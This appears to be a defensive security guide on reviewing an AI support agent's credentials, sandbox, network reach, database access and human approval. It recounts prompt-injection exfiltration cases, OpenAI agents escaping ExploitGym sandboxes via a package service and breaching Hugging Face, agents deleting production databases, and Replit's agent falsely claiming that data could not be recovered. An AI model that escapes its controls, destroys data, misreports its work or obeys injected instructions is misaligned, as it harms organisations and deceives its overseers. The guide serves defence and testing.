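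OpenAI warns that after a broker, the trusted service that issues credentials, stops issuing new tokens, earlier ones still work until they expire or someone revokes them. Some services ask the issuer about every token they receive, but others check only the signature and expiry time, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires.

A short lifetime limits the harm an attacker can do with a token, but a narrow scope often matters more. Suppose an attacker can read ten customer records a second. A five-minute token for the whole table exposes up to 3,000 records, while a token for one customer exposes one record however long it lasts. Short lifetimes also make the agent depend on a working token service. One respondent to the 1Password survey blamed a major outage on an agent that kept using an expired credential, and said the cause took a long time to trace because the company barely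 logged its non-human accounts.

A broker that can issue credentials for every agent is a valuable target because an attacker who controls it may be able to act as any of them. The original break-in would not appear in any individual agent's log. The retailer should protect the broker at least as well as the most sensitive system its credentials give access to.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

The 2025 theft of tokens from Drift shows how much damage an attacker can do with a store of other companies' credentials. Drift is an AI chat agent, sold by Salesloft, that companies put on their websites. They can also connect it to Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts to make these connections.

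According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, Mandiant found that attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, the code-hosting service, between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The attackers bypassed the chat agent and used its tokens directly. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* explains that multi-factor authentication did not stop them because the tokens were already valid.

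Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, omits "potentially", but Google's wording is safer because there may be more tokens at risk than companies that lost data.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed timeline of its breach. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent part of the next two days studying the data and the limits on requests. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Salesloft revoked the Salesforce connections on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August.

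The FBI says the revocation ended the attackers' access to Salesforce through the Salesloft app. For Cloudflare, the revocation came three days after the attackers had taken the data. Short-lived access tokens might not have helped either, because FINRA reports that the attackers also had refresh tokens, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens. Cloudflare has since begun replacing its integration secrets every week. This is sensible, but a weekly change could easily have come too late, because the attackers took less than five days from first login to export.

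Tighter permissions would probably have helped more. A website chat agent has little obvious need to export every support case, and attackers would have found it harder to use a token that worked only from Drift's own servers. Cloudflare recommends both minimal access and restrictions by network address. Drift's separate email connection shows the benefit of a narrow scope. The attackers used its tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but according to Larsen and colleagues, those tokens could not have given them access to accounts whose owners hadn't connected them to Drift.

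Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support-case text and replaced them all, with no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen and colleagues believe that the attackers mainly wanted such credentials. The retailer's ticket history may also contain passwords that customers pasted in, so a token that can read old tickets may give access to much more than addresses and complaints.

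### Agents that nobody uses

Credentials often remain valid after people have stopped using an agent. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports figures from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Some of these agents run only monthly or quarterly, but even a quarterly schedule would not explain 180 days without a run, though it could explain 60.

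Arrakis found that 19% of agents used keys and tokens that never expired and were stored in the agents' own configurations. About a quarter of the dormant agents could still be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent without checking who sent the request. An attacker who finds the address could therefore start a forgotten agent that still has all its old access.

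These figures come from Arrakis's own customers, who may differ from other companies, and the vendor benefits if buyers worry about forgotten agents. They describe exposure rather than successful attacks. Other vendors report similar habits. Token Security found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still had live credentials, and 40% of developers in 1Password's survey gave agents persistent access. In the same survey, 33% of developers who use agents reported a breach or security incident tied to overprivileged non-human identities. Those identities can include ordinary software accounts, so the figure is not a rate of agent incidents.

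Switching off an unused agent isn't enough if its key still works. The six agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents, comparing it regularly with the agents that are actually running, and refusing any agent or key that isn't listed. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of organisations had a real-time registry. The retailer could also set each agent's access to expire on a given date unless its owner renews it. A forgotten agent would then lose its access automatically.

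### Testing permissions and revocation

The reviewer should begin with the agent's **effective permissions**, meaning the actions that services actually allow it to take. The documentation may list only "read orders" even though the account has inherited wider rights from a group. For each credential, the reviewer should get the full list of permissions from the service and use invented records to test a sample of actions that the agent should not be able to perform. Database roles need separate tests. The list should also include other agents that this one can ask for help. Arrakis found agents that received the results of work done under another agent's credentials without any transfer of permissions, as happened with Anthropic's incident-response agent.

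Next, the reviewer should make requests as a low-privileged user, such as a test customer asking for another customer's order or a junior employee asking for something only a manager may see. As in the tests of the tools, the reviewer should also send these requests directly to the service, without the model. If the service complies with a request the model refused, the agent is still a potential confused deputy.

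To test revocation, the reviewer can use a token to request a dummy record once a second, revoke the token, and note when the last request succeeds. If staff revoke the token at 14:00:00 and it still works at 14:09:30, access lasted 570 seconds after revocation. At ten records a second, an attacker could read 5,700 records in that time. The reviewer should repeat the test at every service that accepts the token, because services may check it differently. Each test should continue past the token's normal expiry, in case a refresh token produces a replacement. The reviewer should test stopping the agent separately, since ending a task may leave its tokens valid.

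A few shorter checks cover the rest of the design:

- Copy a test token to another machine, then try it at a different service and for a different customer. All three attempts should fail.
- Put a fake key wherever the agent's real secrets are stored, and try to get the agent to reveal it in the chat, a log or an error message.
- Ask the broker for a credential that the current task doesn't justify, and find out which employees could change the rule that refuses it.
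- Pick one completed refund and ask the retailer's staff to identify the customer, the agent, the task and the credential from the logs alone.
- List every credential issued to an agent, with its owner and the date of its last use. Switch off one dormant test agent, then try its key and its webhook.

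## Network reach and the sandbox

An agent can't use a credential if it can't connect to the service that accepts it, so limiting network reach can partly make up for an account with too many permissions. It can also keep the agent away from systems that need no credential, such as an attacker's server.

### What a sandbox isolates

A sandbox can isolate three things:

- **Files.** Code in the sandbox sees only the folders that someone has chosen to share with it. Claude Cowork can share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion.
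- **Processes.** The code can't inspect or control programs that run outside the sandbox.
- **Network.** The code can open only the connections that the operator allows.

Vendors use "sandbox" for quite different designs, and Anthropic alone has three. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. Claude Code runs on the developer's computer, in a sandbox that allows reads, limits writes to the workspace and denies network access by default. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of an operating system. This adds a barrier that an ordinary container lacks. An ordinary container shares its host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may give code in the container control of the whole machine.

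The reviewer should ask which programs run inside the sandbox. Anthropic first put Cowork's whole agent in the virtual machine, but any failure at start-up made the product unusable. It then moved the agent loop and local MCP servers outside and kept code execution inside. Anthropic considers the security impact of moving the loop minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the code that the agent executes. That may be true for Cowork, but the same layout would give little protection for the support agent, because it has no shell. Its lookup, email and refund tools run as part of the harness, so the retailer would have to put the harness behind the network limits.

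The limits also have to apply before the agent reads anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let Claude Code process files from a folder before the user had agreed to trust that folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent.

Strong isolation can also hide problems from the people who need to see them. Customers' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges this isn't the same as live monitoring.

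### How default-deny egress works

Under a default-deny rule, code in the sandbox can't open an outgoing connection unless someone has approved the destination. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. A firewall outside the sandbox blocks every outgoing connection except the one to a proxy.
2. Code in the sandbox asks the proxy to connect it to a named destination, such as the payment service.
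3. The proxy looks for the name on an allowlist, which is the list of approved destinations.
4. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses the request and logs it.
5. If the name is on the list, the proxy opens the connection, perhaps after further checks.

All of this depends on keeping the firewall, the proxy and the allowlist out of the agent's control, because an agent that can edit its own allowlist can add any destination to it.

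A simple proxy checks only the destination. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can identify the service but not what the agent sends to it. A service-aware proxy reads the request and can check the account, the action and the size. For the retailer, it could allow refunds at the payment service but refuse exports of transactions. Limiting outgoing text to 20 kilobytes per ticket would also help. If each customer record takes up about 1 kilobyte, the whole table is 50 megabytes, but each ticket could let out only about 20 records, or somewhat more if the agent compressed them.

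### Direct and indirect reach

A sandbox has direct reach to a system if code inside the sandbox can open a connection to that system, and indirect reach if the code can get an allowed service to make the connection instead.

A common example is a package mirror, an internal server that supplies software packages so that sandboxes don't have to download them from the internet. The sandbox's firewall rules show only one internal address, which looks harmless. But the mirror has to fetch its packages from an outside source, and an agent that can make it fetch something else can use it to reach outside the sandbox.

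To map indirect reach, the reviewer lists the sandbox's allowed destinations, adds every system those destinations can contact, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. The sandbox's own firewall rules cover only the first round. For the support agent, the work might start like this:

| Allowed service | How data could leave through it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | A message to any address | Whether the service refuses recipients other than the customer on the ticket |
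| Payment service | Refund notes, and notices sent to outside addresses | Whether the agent can set the text or the address |
| Model provider | The prompt, and any feature that stores files or fetches web pages | Which features and accounts the proxy permits |
| Customer database | Exports, and links to other databases | Whether the database server can open outgoing connections |
| Package mirror, if the server uses one | Requests that the mirror passes on to the internet | Whether it can fetch anything except approved packages |

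### Is an allowlist the strongest control?

Clinton calls egress allowlisting "your strongest control against prompt injection". He argues that an attacker who has hijacked an agent still has to get the data out, and can't do that if the agent can connect only to destinations the organisation chose.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, specifically egress controls and a file boundary around the credentials. The exercise used a single prompt, so 24 out of 25 is not a general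 success rate, but it shows that the model's own defences can fail in nearly every run.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team also makes egress controls mandatory, though it claims only that they stop attacks "without additional exploits".

An attacker can steal data through an approved destination, as Anthropic's Cowork showed. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's API, so the API's address was on its allowlist. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's workspace could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as permission to use every function the destination offers. It added a proxy that rejects any request to the API without the session's own token. The new proxy also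 blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent, which closes an indirect route around the allowlist.

Clinton's argument is also mainly about theft. A network allowlist can't stop an agent from deleting files it is supposed to edit, and Anthropic accepts that a compromised Claude could damage anything in the shared workspace.

An allowlist would do little to limit the support agent, which could still send out a stolen customer table through the approved mail service and issue improper refunds through the approved payment service. The list would mostly help if someone compromised the harness or a connector, or if the retailer later added a shell or a web browser. Clinton's claim is reasonable for an agent that runs code or browses the web and whose main risk is data theft. For the retailer, restricting the agent's email to the customer on the ticket would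 probably help more. The retailer should still have an allowlist, because one with four entries is easy to maintain.

### The NCSC's interim advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* lists small and medium organisations among the advice's intended readers, so the advice applies to the retailer as well as to AI developers.

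According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk deployments. It says organisations should deny network connections by default where possible, and use allowlists or service-aware proxies for the connections an agent needs. They should also try to separate the environment where the agent runs from its supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model. The NCSC advises against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework.

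It also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls that contain them and escape from a sandbox. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a sandbox removes all the remaining risk, and should ask what an agent could reach after an escape. If the support agent's server also holds payroll files, an escape would expose them, whereas the agent would gain much less from a server that holds only the harness.

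The NCSC intends to replace its August advice with formal guidance, but none seems to have appeared by late November, so the August advice still seems to be current. The NCSC's newer publications cover other subjects. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes advice of 24 November on defending against attackers who use agents, and ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* covers defenders' use of agents. Because the August advice is a blog post rather than a standard, a vendor cannot claim to have passed it.

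### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit security weaknesses. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran the agents without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review that it uses in its products.

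These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often an ordinary agent would do the same. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a later evaluation found that the production harness and system prompt can make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The incident is much more useful as evidence about the boundaries, which OpenAI describes in its technical report:

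| Boundary | What OpenAI relied on it for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A separate sandbox for each run | Keeping an agent's code away from the host machine | Two agents gained control of the machine beneath their sandboxes |
| No direct internet access | Keeping agents off the public internet | The outbound controls blocked a direct attempt, but agents got out another way |
| An internal package service | Supplying software without direct contact with public sites | The service had internet access and became the main way out |
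| Separation between runs | Making each agent work alone | Agents left messages for one another in the shared package service |
| Security monitoring | Revealing suspicious activity | Alerts led to investigations, but OpenAI did not recognise the wider danger in time |

On 9 July, an agent that already controlled the machine beneath its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then used previously unknown weaknesses to go through the package service. A reviewer who tested only direct connections would have reported that the network boundary held.

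Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

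OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed prohibited internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July.

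By the next day, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI had fixed the known flaws, but the sandboxes could still contact a service that could contact the internet. Removing that route would have protected against flaws nobody had found yet.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its investigators connected the two the next day. OpenAI had tools for monitoring models' reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations.

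OpenAI's first response was to block all outbound access from the research sandboxes, require virtual machines and remove the package service. Its longer-term design has these main parts:

- High-risk workloads get no direct or indirect internet access, except to a cached service for particular tasks.
- Two separate layers enforce the network limits, one at the sandbox and one across the whole cluster.
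- Workloads and compromised services can't change their own network boundaries.
- OpenAI's models regularly attack the environment to check that the limits still hold.

OpenAI lists these measures under "Changes made" but describes several of them as still in progress. A reviewer who found a similar list at the retailer should ask when each change took effect and who tested it.

The independent investigation can't settle whether OpenAI's account of the boundaries is complete. Greenblatt (2026) explains in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the planned repairs, but OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Fortune reports that the investigation covered 7 to 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI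 set the start at 26 June. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, so they had little evidence on the weeks in which OpenAI might have prevented the attack.

### Misconfiguration and permitted access

The failure Anthropic disclosed on 30 July was simpler. Claude models got into the three organisations' systems because a misconfiguration left real systems reachable from the evaluations. The intended boundary was not in place, so the models did not have to find a way past it as the OpenAI agents did. A basic connection test before the evaluations would probably have revealed the mistake, but it would not have found the indirect route the OpenAI agents found.

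In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the network worked as intended, and AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox. In such a case, a technical test of the boundary would reveal no fault, so a reviewer has to question the decision to allow open internet access.

| Case | State of the boundary | What it supports adding to the scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Direct access blocked, indirect route open | Shared services, everything they can contact, and what an agent could reach after an escape |
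| Anthropic's evaluations | Real systems reachable by mistake | The live network settings, with a test before the agent starts |
| AISI's tests | Internet access open on purpose | The reason for each permitted route and the name of the person who accepted it |
| Cowork's file upload | Approved destination open to any account | The accounts and functions available at each approved destination |

The same network mistakes could occur in any deployment. The retailer's server may well use a package mirror, and someone could easily leave a test copy connected to the live payment service.

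### Reachability tests

The reviewer should run these tests from a copy of the support agent's environment with the same network settings. A script should make the requests, since a model might refuse. The reviewer also needs a test server on the internet that records every connection it receives.

- **Connect directly.** Try to reach the test server by name and by numerical address, and try to send it data through name lookups, which some firewalls let through. Every attempt should fail and appear in the log.
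- **Look inward.** Try systems that the agent has no reason to contact, such as payroll, other agents and the cloud provider's management service. In a test copy, also confirm that the live database and payment service are out of reach.
- **Go through each allowed service.** Find out whether the service can fetch a web address, forward a message or store a file that outsiders can read. If a request arrives at the test server, the agent has indirect reach to the internet, even if the firewall allows no direct connection.
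- **Use a stranger's account.** At each approved destination, try to upload a marked file to an account that doesn't belong to the retailer. A proxy that checks only the destination will let this through.
- **Try to change the limits.** From inside the sandbox, attempt to edit the proxy settings, add a network route or create a new server. Repeat this with the credentials of each supporting service.
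- **Assume that the sandbox has failed.** Give the tester administrator access to the host machine and repeat the connection tests. If the only network limit was on that machine, the tester can now switch it off.
- **Look for a shared message board.** Run two copies of the agent that should be separate. Leave a marker from one copy in every shared service and see whether the other can read it.
- **Cause damage inside the boundary.** Delete and overwrite the files the agent may write, then find out what staff can restore.
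- **Repeat the tests automatically.** OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap. A script that runs every night could catch one long before the next review.

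## Database access: reading, changing and recovering data

The support agent needs the customer database for nearly every ticket, so the retailer has to protect the data by limiting what the agent can do there rather than by cutting the connection. The agent could disclose records it reads, change or delete them, or follow malicious instructions that somebody stored in a record earlier. Backups only help the retailer recover from changes and deletions.

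### Why a read-only account can still leak

Every database account has a role, which is a named set of permissions. An account with a read-only role can query records but can't add, alter or delete them. The support agent issues refunds through the payment service and sends replies through the mail service, so it doesn't need to write to the customer database. Removing its write access is an easy first step.

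Read-only access does not keep the data private, because a query for every customer's address is also a read. According to *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) by Supabase, a database hosting company, prompt injection remains the number one concern even when the company's MCP server runs in read-only mode. The agent can still pass on whatever it reads. A very large query can also slow the database for everyone else, so the agent's database role should have a time limit of a few seconds per query.

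A restricted view is a saved query that the agent's role may use instead of the underlying table, which limits what the agent can read. The retailer's view could include a customer's name, order status and delivery date but omit phone numbers and order notes. The agent would then never read text that a customer typed into the notes two years ago.

The support agent's lookup tool should run fixed, parameterised queries, so that the model supplies only a value such as an order number. Analysts may need a tool that lets the model write the whole SQL query, but the support agent doesn't.

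Even database specialists can forget to use a placeholder in a query. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MEXHXGNE · supabase/supabase* (2026) describes a page in Supabase's administration tool that put text from a web link straight into a query, so a hostile link could make a logged-in user run an attacker's commands. Anthropic found the flaw by analysing the code and had not yet reproduced it on a running system.

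### Row-level security and the accounts it ignores

Row-level security is a set of rules inside the database that determine, row by row, which records an account may see or change. For the support agent, it could work like this:

1. A customer logs in and opens a ticket, and the harness tells the database which customer the agent is serving.
2. The lookup tool sends its query.
3. The database compares the customer number in each row with that customer and skips every row that doesn't match.

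Even a query for the whole table would then return only one customer's records. If the retailer switched on row-level security but forgot to write a rule, the database would return no rows, as Arenadata's *Row security policies* explains. That would break the agent but wouldn't expose any customer's records.

In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, row-level security rules never apply to superusers or roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute, and they normally don't apply to a table's owner. A developer in a hurry may connect a new agent through an existing account, which could easily be one of these. A reviewer who read only the rules would then find them correct and miss that they had no effect on the agent. The retailer should give the agent a separate role that owns no tables and cannot bypass the rules.

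Row-level security doesn't cover commands that act on a whole table, such as TRUNCATE, which empties it. It can also leave a gap when the model writes its own SQL, if the harness identifies the customer through a setting that the agent's account can change. A hostile ticket could then get the model to change the setting to another customer and repeat the query. A fixed query avoids this because the model can't write the command that changes the setting.

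### Fifty records per ticket

A customer who ordered as a guest has no account to log in to, so the agent may have to search by surname and postcode and sort through several matches. For these lookups, the retailer could set a limit of 50 records per ticket, which would reduce the worst loss from a single ticket from 50,000 records to 50.

The annual figure is less comforting. If all 24 hostile tickets in a year succeeded and each returned different customers, the retailer would expose 24 × 50 = 1,200 records. The way the limit counts also matters:

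| Limit on lookups | Other customers' records exposed by one hostile ticket | By 24 hostile tickets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 50 per query | 50,000, if the agent repeats the query 1,000 times | 50,000 |
| 50 per ticket | 50 | 1,200 |
| 10 per ticket | 10 | 240 |
| Only the logged-in customer's own record | 0 | 0 |

A persistent attacker could still collect the whole table at 50 records per ticket by sending 1,000 tickets. Over a year, these would add only about 4% to the retailer's 24,000 tickets, which staff might not notice. A second limit across all tickets would slow the attacker. The agent handles about 67 tickets a day, so a cap of 200 records a day would probably be enough for ordinary work. But an attacker could use up the allowance by midday and stop lookups for honest customers, so the retailer would need employees who could take over.

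A record limit is also unreliable when a model can write its own SQL. The model can write a query that combines every customer's address into one long piece of text, which the database will return as a single row, so a limit that counts rows would let it through.

### A hostile ticket and a private table

In mid-2025 the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated a data leak that combined several of these weaknesses. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the scenario. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for Cursor, an AI coding tool, to read a private table called "integration_tokens" and add its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them. Later, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects to the database through Supabase's MCP server, using a role that bypasses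 all row-level security.

The agent in this case was a developer's coding assistant rather than one that answered customers. The retailer could therefore secure its support agent perfectly and still lose data when a developer asks a more privileged agent to look through the tickets. A reviewer should find every agent that reads customer-written text, including those on developers' laptops.

Supabase says its server does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledges that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. Both statements can be true because the database's rules exempt the role the agent used from row-level security. The company also says it knows of no customer who has lost data this way, so this was a demonstration of a risk, not a breach.

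The main missing control was a role that could read tickets and nothing else. Supabase's post of September 2025 describes a read-only mode, a way to limit the server to one project, and a way to switch off groups of tools. Read-only mode would have prevented the leak in this demonstration, because the agent wrote the stolen data back into the database. The agent could still have read the private table and sent the contents out through another tool.

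Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Its main advice is now never to connect agents directly to production data, the live data a business runs on. The retailer's support agent can't do its job without that connection, so the retailer has to depend on the narrow role, the view and the fixed queries.

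The safer settings are also optional. In the July 2026 documentation for its MCP server, Supabase recommends read-only mode and access to a single project by default, and its setup pages fill in both. But both settings are parameters in the server's web address, and anyone who leaves out the project parameter gives the agent access to every project in the account. A reviewer should read the address each agent uses.

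### An agent that deleted a company's database

On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging (test) environment of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It found a token in an unrelated file and deleted the production database in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

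Crane, who founded PocketOS, wrote that the volume's backups disappeared with it and that the newest backup he could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

The agent deleted the disk that held the database without ever logging in to the database, so a read-only role would not have prevented the deletion. Clinton advises companies that fear losing a production database to remove the delete action from the agent's tools, but adds that coding and browser agents may find other ways to delete things. A reviewer therefore has to check the hosting account as well as the database.

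Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree that two controls were missing. The token was created to manage domain names but gave access to far more. Railway's API also carried out deletions immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the rest. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token to particular tasks. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens already existed, though he admits the design made it easy to pick the broadest. Crane believed the backups were lost, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies elsewhere. Railway did recover the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports. But more than 30 hours after the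 deletion, Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible, and it is hard for customers to plan a recovery around backups they don't know about.

Railway already knew about the gap. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer that deleting a volume through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that these deletions would now wait 48 hours too. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups.

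This fix would probably have spared PocketOS a terrible weekend, but it covers only deleted volumes. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for help after a command inside the database destroyed a company's tables. The accepted answer was that the disk was intact, so the safeguards from the PocketOS case did not apply. The 48-hour window also helps little if nobody notices the loss in time, for example over a long weekend.

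### Keeping test and production data apart

In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. This could happen because the development version and the live app shared one database, which SaaStr had not realised. SaaStr had also declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but no control enforced it.

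The agent then falsely claimed that recovery was impossible. SaaStr recovered its data, but the claim nearly deterred the company from trying. Employees should follow a recovery procedure from a document that the agent did not write, whatever the agent reports.

Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. Its agent can no longer modify the production database, according to Replit's current documentation. Some risk remains because publishing an app applies structural changes from the development database to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The agent can still read production data for most apps through a read-only copy, so the separation protects much better against deletion than against disclosure.

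Invented customers would be better for the retailer's tests than a full copy of the real customer table. Testing on a copy would protect the original from damage, but the copy would be a second place from which 50,000 records could leak, and it would probably be less well protected.

### Backups that the agent cannot reach

Backups should be kept in a separate account where no credential within the agent's reach can alter the files or the backup settings. Settings matter because, for example, Railway's point-in-time recovery can return a database to a chosen moment, but switching it off can also delete the archive it depends on. For a single database server, switching it off takes effect only after someone reviews and deploys the change. The security review should check whether the agent could also review and deploy that change.

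Backups also expire. Railway keeps daily snapshots for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. That is enough for a deletion noticed within the hour. But if the retailer added the tool for changing contact details, and the agent put wrong addresses on some accounts for three weeks without anyone noticing, all the daily snapshots would contain errors. An older weekly snapshot might not, but restoring it would discard three weeks of genuine changes.

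A better tool would change only one field for one customer at a time and save the old value, so that staff could reverse bad changes individually. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs, and the retailer should protect this change history in the same way.

### What to test

The reviewer should run these tests on a copy of the database with the agent's credentials, both through the model and by calling the database directly.

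- **Identify the role.** Find out whether the agent's account is an administrator, owns any tables or can bypass row-level security. Then query the whole table and check that only one customer's records come back.
- **Try to write.** Attempt to add, change and delete a record, and to empty a table. Run every stored function the role can call, because some functions use their author's permissions instead of the caller's.
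- **Push the record limit.** Request 51 records in one query, then 50 records twice within the same ticket. If the agent can write SQL, ask for every address joined into one row.
- **Include the other agents.** Repeat the prompt injection tests with every agent that can read customer records, including the developers' assistants.
- **Attack from outside the database.** Search the agent's machine for credentials to the hosting account. Use any that turn up to try deleting a test volume, its backups and the recovery settings.
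- **Check the separation.** Change a record in the test copy and confirm that production stays the same. Then publish a structural change and see who has to approve it.

The last test is a timed restore. The reviewer deletes the copy without warning the people who will recover it, and they restore it to a clean machine using only the written procedure. Timing ends when they can look up a known order and the record counts match. If the deletion happens at 14:00, the newest backup dates from 02:00, and both checks pass at 17:30, the retailer would lose 12 hours of changes and be without its database for three and a half hours. The risk owner can compare both figures with what the business can tolerate.

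The team should also check the restored data against other systems before restarting the agent. After PocketOS restored an old backup, its database was missing some newer customers whom the payment company was still billing. Similarly, the support agent might repeat refunds issued during the missing 12 hours, because the restored database would have no record of them.

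## Human approval, monitoring and shutdown

A restore repairs data after the damage has happened. People can also step in earlier, by refusing an action before it takes effect or by stopping the agent partway through. How much harm they can still prevent depends on when they act:

| Control | What it can still prevent at the retailer | What it is too late for |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The refund or email waiting for a decision | Anything the agent did without asking, such as reading the customer table |
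| Detection | The calls that would have followed the alert | The calls that finished before it |
| Shutdown | New actions, if it closes every route | Refunds that the payment service has already accepted |
| Recovery | Lasting errors in records and balances | Disclosure of data to a stranger |

### What the approver has to see

OpenAI advises showing approvers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, rather than only the name of a familiar service. For example, a prompt could read "Refund $80 for order 4417 to the card that paid for it" instead of "Allow payment service?" A second line could mention any earlier refund on the same order.

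*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in production tools show a raw command on a single line, which can be dangerously uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of file damage in that study.

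Even an exact description of one action can mislead the approver if the harm comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The support agent could do something similar by putting one customer's address in another customer's refund note.

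Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny requests through one of four interfaces:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
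| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

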